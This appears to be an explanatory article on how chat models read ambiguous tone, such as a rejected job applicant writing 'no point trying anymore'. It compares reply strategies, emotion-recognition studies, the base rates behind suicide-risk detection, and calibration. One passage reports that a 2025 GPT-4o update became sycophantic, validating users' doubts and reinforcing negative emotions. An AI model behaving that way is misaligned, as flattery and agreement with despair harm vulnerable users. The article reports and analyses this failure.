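# When a user's tone is ambiguous: how conversational AI should choose between asking, hedging and committing

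## One message, three readings, and the replies open to a model

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer typed messages in ordinary language. Each is built on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People use these systems for practical work, such as drafting a letter or fixing code, and in the same conversation they mention how things are going. They grumble, joke and occasionally disclose serious trouble. The model has to reply from the text alone, without seeing the user's face or hearing their voice.

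Psychologists use the word *affect* for what a person feels, as distinct from what the person says. *Tone* is the set of signs in a message from which a reader infers affect or intent, such as word choice, punctuation, a "lol" or an unusually short answer. Tone is ambiguous when the same signs fit more than one *reading*, or interpretation of what the writer feels or wants.

Take an invented case. A user has had a model's help with a job application, mostly with the cover letter. The user comes back to the conversation, reports a rejection, and writes:

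> lol ok. guess that settles it, no point trying anymore

The message could be a rueful joke from someone who is exaggerating a setback for effect and will keep applying. It could also come from someone in a low mood who was hurt by the rejection, opened with "lol" to hide it, and would welcome some comfort. Or it could come from someone with suicidal thoughts, for whom the rejection is the latest of many bad things and "trying" means staying alive. Human readers often disagree about the tone of a message like this, so a model's difficulty with it is not only a flaw in the model.

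The rejected applicant's message is hard to interpret partly because "trying" has no object. Such gaps are common in language and often harmless. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, use questions like "Why can it fly?", which a user asks a model after both a helicopter and an owl have been mentioned. The user can resolve that ambiguity by saying which one they mean. Filling the gap in the applicant's message helps much less, because "No point trying to get a job anymore" could still be a joke or come from someone in despair.

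### Feeling, want and danger

The message leaves three separate things unclear: what the user feels, what the user wants from the reply, and whether the user is in danger.

The user may want to vent or may want advice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) describe venting as open-ended disclosure aimed at emotional release and acknowledgment, and advice-seeking as more regulated and directed at a solution. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) makes a matching distinction between replies, counting advice, referral and teaching as informational support, and empathy, validation and concern as emotional support. A user who writes "ok." may want neither kind of support and may simply want to end the conversation and be left alone.

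Any of the three can be clear while the others are not. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice given by language models, includes a user who is furious that a coworker took credit for an idea. The user writes "I just need to vent" and rules out advice. A reply that validates the anger and then suggests a talk with the manager fails the test. Here, both the anger and what the user wants are clear. If the rejected applicant had added "just venting, no advice please", what the applicant wanted would be just as clear, but the feeling and the danger would be as uncertain as before, because people vent about small annoyances and also about wanting to die.

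A message can also be clear in one respect and ambiguous in another. "I'm gutted" makes the feeling clear but not whether the user wants sympathy or a list of job vacancies. If a user writes that they plan to kill themselves tonight and ends with "lol", the danger is clear even though the tone is hard to read.

Each of the three readings combines judgments about what the user feels, what they want, and whether they are in danger. In the "rueful joke" reading, the user has a mild feeling, wants banter or the next task, and is in no danger. But a user can also joke about suicide and mean it, or be miserable but safe and want only to finish the next cover letter. A reply that seems to respond only to the feeling still implies a judgment about what the user wants and whether they are in danger, even if it mentions neither.

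The topic of a conversation is a poor guide to how carefully a model should respond. A *sensitive setting* is one in which misreading the user could hurt them, such as a conversation about grief, illness or self-harm. This conversation was about a cover letter, but a single message may have made it a sensitive setting.

### Six possible replies

A model *commits* when it replies as if one reading were true. It can do so openly, by stating its assumption, or silently. For factual questions, *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) distinguishes answers that state an assumed interpretation from direct answers that don't. A *tentative reflection* states a guess about what the user feels in a form that is easy to correct. *Hedging* means wording a reply to suit several readings, or saying that the reading is uncertain. A *clarifying question* is one whose answer would show which reading is right,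 so not every question counts.

Ellinger and Groh use a coarser scheme that counts any conditional or speculative wording as hedging, which would probably include a tentative reflection. The two are worth separating when the subject is feelings, because a reflection offers one guess rather than keeping several open as a hedge does.

| Kind of reply | A sample |
|---|---|
| Silent commitment to the light reading | "Ha, their loss. Send me the next listing and we'll rework the letter." |
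| Silent commitment to the crisis reading | "I'm very concerned about your safety. Please contact a crisis line or the emergency services now." |
| Tentative reflection | "It sounds as if this one really stung, joke or not. Tell me if I've misread that." |
| Hedge | "I can't tell whether you're joking or having an awful day. If it's a joke, the next application can wait until you feel like it. If it's more than that, we can talk about it here." |
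| Direct question | "When you say there's no point trying anymore, are you having thoughts of suicide?" |
| Help combined with a question | "I'm sorry, that's a poor return on all that work. I can help you aim the letter at another job whenever you like. Before that, though: did you mean the job hunt, or are you also having thoughts of suicide?" |

The breezy first reply works well if the user is joking. If the user is low, the reply is too cheerful, and the user will probably not write back to correct it, since that would mean saying outright what they had used the "lol" to avoid saying. If the user is suicidal, the conversation moves on to job listings and the model has missed a chance to help. The mistake may not show in the transcript, because the user may just type "thanks" or go quiet, as a contented user might.

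A slightly different light reply, such as "Yeah, this job market is hopeless," would do more harm. Chi and colleagues distinguish soothing a user from endorsing the user's account of events or of who is to blame, and this reply is endorsement. Two people joking would take it as ordinary banter, but a user who half believes that trying is pointless would take it as agreement.

If the crisis reply is a mistake, the mistake is at least visible. A user who was joking is startled or annoyed. A user who was feeling low, and wanted somebody to acknowledge that rejection is miserable, finds an ordinary disappointment treated as an emergency. Either user may keep their feelings out of later conversations, so a reply that looked cautious can make the next ambiguous message harder to read. Even when the user is in crisis, the reply is incomplete, because the model has asked nothing and still does not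 know whether the user is safe tonight.

A user can easily correct a tentative reflection by saying "nah, I'm fine," though one who was joking may find it a little heavy. The main weakness is that the guess covers only disappointment, so a user with suicidal thoughts can truthfully agree that the rejection stung without mentioning those thoughts. Some users may also accept a guess just because it was offered, which is one reason to invite them to disagree.

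A hedged reply isn't based on a single reading of the message, so it can't be wrong in quite the same way as a reply that commits to one, but it can offer too little under all three. The user who is joking gets a short analysis of the joke, the user who feels low gets sympathy with a condition attached, and the user in danger gets an offer to talk that doesn't mention suicide. Each has to work out which part of the reply applies to them. A less obvious hedge, such as "Sorry, that's a rotten answer to get", suits a joke and a disappointment about equally well but doesn't address the danger at all.

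A direct question can only clear up the uncertainty it is about. "Do you want to vent, or look at next steps?" is a sensible way to find out what the user wants, but a user in danger can answer it without revealing the danger. "You okay?" hardly clarifies anything, since the answer "yeah lol" fits all three readings. The question in the table is about the danger itself. If the user was joking, it is jarring, but they can correct the misreading with one word. If the user was low, the model may seem to have skipped their disappointment and gone straight to the worst case.

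Asking a clarifying question can itself be risky. Ellinger and Groh score every clarification as correct because it seeks more information without committing to an interpretation. That is reasonable for questions about helicopters and owls, but a question about suicide shows the user that suicide is one of the model's possible readings, and the user reacts to that as well as to the question. *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Questions in Social Dialogs* (Svikhnushina, Voinea and colleagues, 2022) separates what a question asks for from the emotional effect the asker intends. Its example is "What happened!?", which can express interest or concern depending on the feelings of the person who has just spoken. A user can also misread the tone of a model's question.

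The last reply in the table gives both the joking user and the low user something they can use at once, and it still asks about suicide. Some tests of clarification do not allow such a mixed reply. The evaluation prompt in *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn clarification, requires the model to begin with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". That split makes sense for a travel itinerary with no dates, because the model can say little until the user supplies them, but a model can offer sympathy over a rejection while it asks its question. However, a user who would rather not discuss suicide can take up the combined reply's offer about the letter and ignore the question. Unless the model returns to the question, the reply has then achieved little more than the first one did.

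Some of these mistakes are much worse than others, and the likelihood of each reading also matters, so the table alone does not show which reply is best.

### How a chat model comes to have a default manner

Without special instructions, a model is more likely to produce some of these replies than others. This tendency comes from training, which has two main stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict all sorts of text, including novels, forum threads, manuals and transcripts. A model at this stage could continue the rejected applicant's message in many ways, such as with a friend's joke, a stranger's sneer or a counsellor's question. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching the model to simulate a wide range of characters. It describes the second stage, post-training, as drawing out and refining one of these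 characters, the Assistant.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains ChatGPT. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes replies to a prompt, the company's system rates them using several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the company includes and how much weight it gives each one.

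Some of the judgement is automated. Anthropic has its model, Claude, use the company's guiding document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), to produce training material, including sample replies and rankings of possible replies. The document acknowledges that a developer cannot avoid shaping a model's personality, since "even inaction is a kind of action". A model can have a usual way of answering messages like "lol ok" even if nobody at the company has thought about them, because it carries over what human or automated judges preferred in other conversations.

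Those preferences can lead a model to the wrong reply. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained with an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the user. The updated model validated users' doubts and reinforced negative emotions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Such a model might well have agreed with the rejected applicant that there was no point.

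This kind of training puts clarifying questions at a particular disadvantage. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, point out that a supportive move may take several turns to show its effect, so preferences between single replies are a poor basis for crediting earlier decisions. A judge comparing two first replies to the applicant may see a warm, finished answer beside a bare question, but never sees the later reply that the question would have improved.

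## How often people and machines misread tone

People often misjudge tone in writing, and they overestimate how well their own tone comes across. In one of five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005), students sent a partner short statements, some serious and some sarcastic, either by email or as a voice recording. Senders expected their partners to tell which were sarcastic about 78% of the time in either medium. Partners who heard a recording were right 73% of the time, while those who read an email were right 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

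Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism. A person who types a sarcastic sentence "hears" it in a sarcastic voice and finds it hard to imagine a reader who doesn't. The rejected applicant may likewise think "lol ok" makes their mood obvious. A model has one advantage over the email readers because its context includes the application and the rejection, while they judged isolated statements from a stranger.

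### Where the right answers come from

To score how well a machine reads emotion, researchers need a set of correct answers, which usually come from other readers. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents a widely used set, built from about 58,000 English Reddit comments. Three raters read each comment and picked from 27 emotions or "neutral". They could pick several, but only emotions they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. If no two raters agreed on any emotion, two more people rated the comment. Raters saw only the comment, without its author, its forum or the comment it answered.

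At least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but at least three shared one on only 31%. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the individual ratings and found that all the raters chose the same emotion for just 13.6% of the texts. For 6.3%, no two raters had any label in common.

Agreement also varies widely between emotions. Demszky and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.75 for gratitude, 0.56 for love, 0.47 for amusement, 0.34 for sadness, 0.18 for disappointment and 0.10 for grief. Raters tended to agree on emotions that have their own vocabulary, such as "thanks" for gratitude. The word most strongly tied to amusement was "lol". A model trained on these labels would have good statistical grounds for calling the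 applicant amused. The applicant might be disappointed underneath, but human raters seldom agree about disappointment.

Readers can agree closely about unstated emotions. For *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) had a language model write 1,000 short scenes in which one event pleases one person and upsets another. The scenes contain no emotion words, but each includes a trigger that should let readers infer the emotion. A scene about relief, for instance, needs a threat that has passed. Two annotators chose among five positive emotions for one person and five negative ones for the other, and agreed on 84% of the positive emotions and 89% of the negative ones. Readers can evidently infer unstated feelings when a text supplies the right facts, but people who type one-line messages to a chatbot have no reason to supply them.

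### Current models on written emotion

Most of these tests report an F1 score, which combines the share of real cases of an emotion that a model finds with how often the model is right when it names that emotion. A perfect score is 1. The usual summary, macro-F1, gives every emotion equal weight, so a model can't do well just by recognising the common ones.

Current models do about as well as specialised classifiers on broad emotion categories. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and several other systems on social-media posts in five languages. The systems chose between joy, sadness, anger and fear, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Averaged over ten datasets, the best systems, including GPT-6 Luna, scored about 0.01 below classifiers trained on each dataset, though the test sets were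 too small to rule out a gap of 0.04 or 0.05. On individual datasets, either approach could win by as much as 0.22.

However, the test was easier than reading tone in a real conversation. Piccolo and colleagues removed 5,237 texts that expressed more than one of the four emotions. They also offered no neutral option, so the test did not measure how well the models could distinguish emotional texts from neutral ones, which is part of the difficulty with "lol ok".

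Scores drop when the distinctions are finer and there are no emotion words. GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models on the two-person scenes, with a macro-F1 of 0.67. Someone who knew which person was pleased and then guessed among the five emotions would score about 0.20. GPT-5.5 did best on fear (0.89) and embarrassment (0.82) and worst on joy (0.31). It found 96% of the cases of relief, but it overused the label, and only 42% of the people it called relieved were actually relieved. It labelled most of the joy and gratitude it missed as relief.

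Gratitude is one of the emotions on which models and people agree most in the Reddit comments. Inoshita and colleagues compared how often raters and a model chose each of 28 labels. For gratitude, the correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76, where 0 would mean no relationship. In the scenes, where nobody may write "thanks", GPT-5.5 recognized gratitude only 36% of the time. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast fits a pattern in the Reddit data, where agreement was highest for emotions with obvious verbal markers. For approval, which readers often have to infer from context, the correlation was at most 0.15.

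Some of the errors are also systematic. Inoshita and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older Llama 3.1 8B chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, "annoyance" about 10 points more often, and "neutral" 12 to 14 points less often. Their sample overrepresented texts on which raters disagreed, so the gaps on ordinary comments may be smaller. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, overused "neutral" instead. Depending on the model, an assistant could therefore read irritation into a busy user's flat "ok." or miss it when the user is irritated.

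*Emo-Jev* (Piccolo and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three other language models on eight datasets. Two ask only whether a text is sarcastic, and the other six cover sentiment, emotion and humour. The strongest language model averaged a macro-F1 of 0.67 over all eight, but a model could reach that average with quite different scores on sarcasm. There is also no single chance level to compare it with, because guessing would be right half the time on a two-way question about sarcasm and much less often on the finer emotion tasks. The result does show that the fast, inexpensive models many products use do not yet read tone reliably.

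### Emotion in a voice

Many people now talk to models instead of typing. The evidence is mixed on whether models judge tone better when they hear the user. They might be expected to, because Kruger and colleagues' listeners did much better than their readers.

*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model that accepts audio, on recordings and transcripts of natural podcast speech from the MSP-Podcast collection. The model named the majority emotion 42% of the time without special training, and 50% after training on the full spread of human ratings. Random guessing among the collection's usual eight main emotions would be right 12.5% of the time. But macro-F1, which gives every emotion equal weight, rose only from 0.27 to 0.30, so much of the accuracy must come from the common emotions. Larger and newer models may do considerably better.

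In one study, a speaker's voice was a much better guide to how excited they sounded to others than to how excited they felt. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on MuSE, a set of unscripted monologues rated by both observers and the speakers themselves. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no agreement, the audio model predicted observers' ratings of activation (how calm or excited someone is) reasonably well, at 0.48, but scored only 0.03 on the speakers' own ratings.

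More training data of the same kind might not fix this, since the observers had the same trouble. Their ratings of activation did not agree with the speakers' own at all. A person who sounds calm may not be, and a listener can't hear the difference. Valence was easier to predict. Models that worked from the transcript scored about 0.3 against the speakers' own ratings, compared with about 0.6 against the observers'.

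Scores were much higher when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, reached 0.8 on valence for the most personally significant monologues, while all scores fell to around zero for the least significant ones. The same model also assigned the significance scores, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those by hand, so the exact figures need confirming. If the pattern holds, a model can predict fairly well whether someone speaking at length about a bereavement feels good or bad, but can infer very little from a throwaway remark.

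### What readers see and what writers report

Most of the scores above measure whether a model agrees with readers. A user who says "nah, I'm fine" or "no, I really am upset" is judging the model by the tone they intended, and several researchers have asked writers directly what they meant.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social-media posts from 123 people in the United States. The writers marked which of 28 emotion labels their own posts expressed, and six readers and five language models then tried to recover those labels. The readers scored a macro-F1 of around 0.3 and the models 0.40. A random guess at a single label would be right about one time in 28. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have long since been superseded. They outscored the readers mainly by finding more of the emotions that writers had marked,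 and were hardly more precise when they named one. On sadness and grief, readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer did as well as the models or better.

Many of the worst mismatches involved posts that their writers had called neutral despite obvious emotional cues. Others came from Reddit discussions whose earlier comments the readers could not see.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, separated three things that most datasets don't distinguish: what the author felt when the event happened, what the author meant the post to express, and what readers took from it. They gathered 7,200 posts with images from 1,101 authors and had three readers judge each of 1,440 posts. The table gives F1 scores for identifying the emotion in the post, including those of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that processes both text and images. With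 six emotions in equal numbers, guessing would score about 0.17.

| Emotion | One reader against another | Reader against author | Qwen3-VL-8B against author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Sadness | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Fear | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Disgust | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Surprise | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

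Readers agree with one another more than with the author, and the gap is widest for joy, which seems the easiest emotion to recognise. Adding readers helps little because they tend to make the same mistake. A majority vote of three scored 0.48, compared with 0.47 for one reader. When a panel of raters agrees that a message is cheerful, that is good evidence of how the message reads but weaker evidence of how its author felt.

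In about 10% of the posts, the main emotion the author expressed differed from the main one they had felt. Readers' scores were 0.25 lower on those posts. Authors often left out negative feelings and rarely added new ones, so when a post's tone is misleading, its author probably felt worse than it suggests. The same may be true of a user who opens with "lol", although people may be franker with a chatbot than with their followers.

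Much of the error came from not knowing what had happened. Bagdon and colleagues asked both the writers and the readers of posts to describe the event behind each one. Readers scored 0.34 where the two descriptions were least alike and 0.61 where they were most alike. Models scored 0.51 when trained on the posts and 0.60 when trained on the writers' descriptions instead. Knowing what happened therefore helps a good deal, but readers are often wrong even then.

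People can also find a reading convincing when it differs from what the writer reported. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three expert coders compared the emotion a writer had disclosed with the one a language model assigned to the same text. Two of the three chose the model's label more often, partly because it was more specific. The coders didn't agree well with each other, and writers' reports can also be wrong, since people forget or lack a word for what they feel. Even so, an expert's preference for the model's label doesn't show that the user would accept it. A similar gap appeared in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), which tested a vision model on people taking objects from a robot. The model scored 0.86 for similarity to observers' descriptions of the people's emotions and 0.69 for similarity to what the people themselves reported.

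### Whose tone is misread more often

Li and colleagues tested whether readers recognize emotions better in posts by people like themselves. Half the readers of each post matched the author's age group, gender and race, and the other half differed on at least two of the three. On average, the matched readers found 39% of the emotions that authors had marked, and the others found 35%. The difference is statistically reliable but small compared with the errors both groups made, and the subgroups were too small to show which trait mattered.

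The finding still matters for models because people label their training data. The 82 GoEmotions raters were all native English speakers from India, while Reddit's users are disproportionately young men. Demszky and colleagues warn that the raters' background probably affects any model trained on the data. Earlier research had found that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion along largely the same dimensions, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it for slang and in-jokes.

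Telling a model who the user is does little to correct the problem. When Li and colleagues added the author's age, gender and race to the prompt, the models' labels changed slightly and their median score stayed at 0.4. Such details can even mislead. In studies of people, European Americans express emotions such as pride more strongly, while Latin Americans more strongly express emotions that tie a person to others, such as guilt. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) gave language models personas from both groups. For emotions that tie a person to others, every model except Qwen reversed the human pattern and had the European American persona express them more strongly. That experiment tested how models portray people, not how they read them, but a model with the wrong expectations about a group is unlikely to adjust correctly when reading its members' tone.

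None of these studies compared writers by dialect, by whether they were writing in a second language, or by whether they were autistic. There is reason to expect misreadings in each case. For example, a second-language writer may sound curt without meaning to, and an autistic user may mean "I'm fine" literally. Averages over all writers don't show how much more often models misread these users.

### A rare danger makes most alarms false

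The errors discussed so far involve fairly common emotions. Suicidal intent is rare among a chatbot's users, which affects how to interpret the results of even a very good detector.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites the same estimate as roughly 1.2 million people a week.

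Suppose a company runs a detector on a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are at risk. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the people at risk, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it correctly leaves 99% of the others unflagged. All these figures are invented, and the detector's are better than most of the scores above.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
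| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 people flagged, 1,350 (about 12%) are at risk, and the other 88% are false alarms. The detector wrongly flags only about one safe user in a hundred, but there are so many safe users that false alarms far outnumber correct flags. At the scale of 1.2 million people at risk, the same detector would wrongly flag about 8 million users every week and miss 120,000 who were at risk.

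In general, if *p* is the share of people at risk, the share of flags that are right is

*p* × sensitivity ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

Even with a sensitivity of 100%, only 13% of the flags would be right. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but for even half the flags to be right, specificity would have to rise to almost 99.9%. Running the detector on every message makes false alarms more likely, because each message is another chance for one. If those chances were independent, a user who is not at risk and sent 50 messages would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice they are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 1%.

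A flag raises the probability that a user is suicidal from 0.15% to about 12%, nearly eighty times higher. That is about one flagged user in eight, which is too many to ignore when the danger is death but too few to treat a flag as a finding that the user is suicidal. A flag justifies finding out more. A company that sent every flagged user the crisis reply to the applicant would be wrong about seven in eight of them. The absence of a flag doesn't establish that a user is safe either, as the 150 missed users show. OpenAI's 0.15% counts explicit signs, so it may not include people who hide their intentions behind a joke.

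The applicant, who has just written "no point trying anymore", is more likely to be at risk than a random user. Suppose 2% of the people who send such a message are in danger. Out of 10,000 of them, the same detector would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 98, so about 65% of its flags would be right. But the 99% specificity came from all users, most of whom write nothing that could be mistaken for despair. The detector would surely raise more false alarms among people who joke about giving up. If its specificity fell to 90% for this group, it would wrongly flag 980 of the 10,000, and only 16% of its flags would be right.

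## Measuring a model's uncertainty about what a user feels

A detector that only flags a message or lets it pass is little help to a model choosing among six kinds of reply, because the best reply depends on how likely each reading is. A 2% chance that the applicant is in danger can call for a different reply than a 30% chance. A model's *interpretive uncertainty* is the set of probabilities it gives to the different readings of a message. Chat models don't normally show these probabilities, so researchers have to elicit them and then check whether they are accurate.

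### Getting probabilities out of a model

One method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. A language model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. At temperature 0 its answers are nearly identical, and they vary more as the temperature rises. If a model calls the applicant's message amused in seven runs out of ten and disappointed in the other three, the researcher records probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

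Repeated sampling easily misses rare interpretations. If a model interprets a message as suicidal in 2% of runs, a sample of ten runs will miss that interpretation 82% of the time, and a sample of forty will miss it 45% of the time.

Researchers can also ask the model to state a number, such as the share of readers who would call the message amused. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared this with sampling on open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included judging whether GoEmotions comments expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. In 95% of the matched comparisons, stated probabilities predicted how much people disagreed about a text better than sampling did, but they predicted the majority's answer better in only 28%. The wording of the prompts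 may explain part of the difference, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, which encourages the model to give the same answer every time.

Ni and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On the texts that divided people most, these models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing them to think for longer rarely helped, although asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did. In a sample of outputs the researchers read, the reasoning-trained models mostly concentrated on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way. The models tested were DeepSeek-R1 and its relatives, which newer ones have since replaced. Because this kind of training is now common, researchers should repeat the test on current models.

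A third method suits answers in free text. "They're kidding" and "it's a joke" express the same reading in different words, so researchers use another model to group answers that mean the same thing, then treat each group's share of the answers as its probability. This avoids a fixed list of emotions, but the grouping can go wrong in high-stakes cases. "I've given up on everything" implies "I've given up on the job hunt", so a rule that merges two answers whenever one implies the other would group a possible crisis with a career decision.

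### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose five people read the applicant's message without context. Three label it amusement, one annoyance and one neutral. The shares of readers who choose each label are the message's *label distribution*, here 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A model gives the same three labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 when one label has all the probability, and with three labels it can reach 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely. The formula is

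*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the probability of label *k* and Σ means adding up over all the labels. For the readers this comes to 1.37 bits, and for the model to 0.16 bits. The model is far more certain than the readers are as a group.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no label in common. It compares the entropy of their average, *m*, with the average of their entropies:

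JSD(*p*, *q*) = *H*(*m*) − ½[*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*)]

In the example, *m* is 0.79, 0.105 and 0.105, with an entropy of 0.951 bits. The two original distributions have an average entropy of 0.766 bits, so the divergence is 0.185 bits. An accuracy test would not detect this gap, because the model's top label is the one the majority chose.

The *Brier score* applies when there is one correct answer. It adds up the squared errors:

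Brier = Σ (*q*ₖ − *y*ₖ)²

Here *q*ₖ is the model's probability for label *k*, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The score ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A confident model scores close to 0 when it is right and close to 2 when it is wrong. Over many cases, a model gets the best average score by giving the true probabilities.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the thing turns out to be true. To measure it, researchers usually sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of its top label. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that were correct. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

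ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *N* is the total. If a model is 90% confident about 100 messages and right about 70 of them, the gap for that bin is 0.2.

The table compares the confident model with one that reproduces the readers' shares exactly.

| Measure | Model giving 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Model giving 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
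| Entropy | 1.37 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Divergence from the readers | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score if amusement is correct | 0.24 | 0.0006 |
| Brier score if annoyance is correct | 1.04 | 1.94 |
| Brier score averaged over the five readers' answers | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy if the majority is correct | 0.40 | 0.02 |

### How well models match human disagreement

Inoshita and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a large scale. They took 2,000 GoEmotions comments, chosen so that readers agreed fully on a quarter and not at all on another quarter. They added 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, where readers rate how pleasant, excited and in control a text seems on scales from 1 to 5. Four models with no special training for the task judged each text 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures, which produced 640,000 responses. For comparison, the researchers included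 RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model that had already been trained on the GoEmotions labels.

The table gives the results for GoEmotions. The entropy correlation measures whether a model's answers vary more on texts that divide readers more. A value of 1 would mean that the model's variation and the readers' disagreement always rise together, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

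| Model | Divergence from readers | Entropy correlation | Divergence after isotonic correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the labels | 0.30 | 0.47 | not tested |

Correlations of about 0.2 are too weak to be much use in a conversation. An assistant that asked for clarification whenever its sampled labels varied would often ask about messages that people find clear and fail to ask about messages that people read differently.

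Ambiguity accounts for only part of the divergence. Even on comments where every reader chose the same emotion, the four models diverged from the readers by 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. One reason is the tilt towards negative emotions described earlier, which all but Qwen3-8B shared. Subtracting each label's average excess reduced the divergence from 0.56 to 0.51 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.58 to 0.52 for Llama. It increased the divergence for Qwen3-8B, which had less of a tilt to remove.

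Isotonic regression worked better for the three tilted models. For each emotion, it learns a curve that never falls and converts the model's rate into the readers' rate. It reduced those models' divergence from the readers by 12 to 14%, but Qwen3-8B again got slightly worse. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule, reduced divergence by no more than about 4%. These corrections take little compute, but a company would first need a sample of human-labelled messages, and even the corrected models diverged from the readers much more than RoBERTa did.

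Qwen3-8B's lower divergence is also less impressive than it looks. On EmoBank it had the smallest average error of the four models, but its ratings correlated least with readers' ratings of pleasantness, at 0.49 compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini. Most of its ratings were near the middle of the scale, which avoids large errors without distinguishing one text from another. A model that called most messages neutral could score well in the same way, but it wouldn't help with the applicant.

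These results probably understate what current models can do. All four models were small even by the standards of April 2026, when the paper appeared. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that training on human labels closes the gap and model size does not, but they tested no large model. Ni and colleagues tested models of up to 671 billion parameters and found that size helped, though less on texts where people were sharply divided. Their small models trained on human labels still beat the best large ones on GoEmotions, which supports the conclusion about training. The 2026 experiment also estimated probabilities by sampling, and the same models might have matched readers better if asked to state the shares directly. Finally, Inoshita and colleagues do not say whether RoBERTa's training data included any of the 2,000 test comments, and any overlap would exaggerate its lead.

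### Calibration when there is no agreed answer

The last row of the worked example looks wrong because the model that reproduces the readers' shares has a gap of 0.40 between confidence and accuracy, while the one that gives almost no weight to two of the five readers has a gap of 0.02. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this problem is general. If researchers treat the majority's label as correct, a model that reproduces the readers' exact shares is always right, because its top label is always the majority's. Its confidence is below 100% whenever anyone dissents, so it appears underconfident. Its calibration score could improve only if its probabilities no longer matched the readers' shares.

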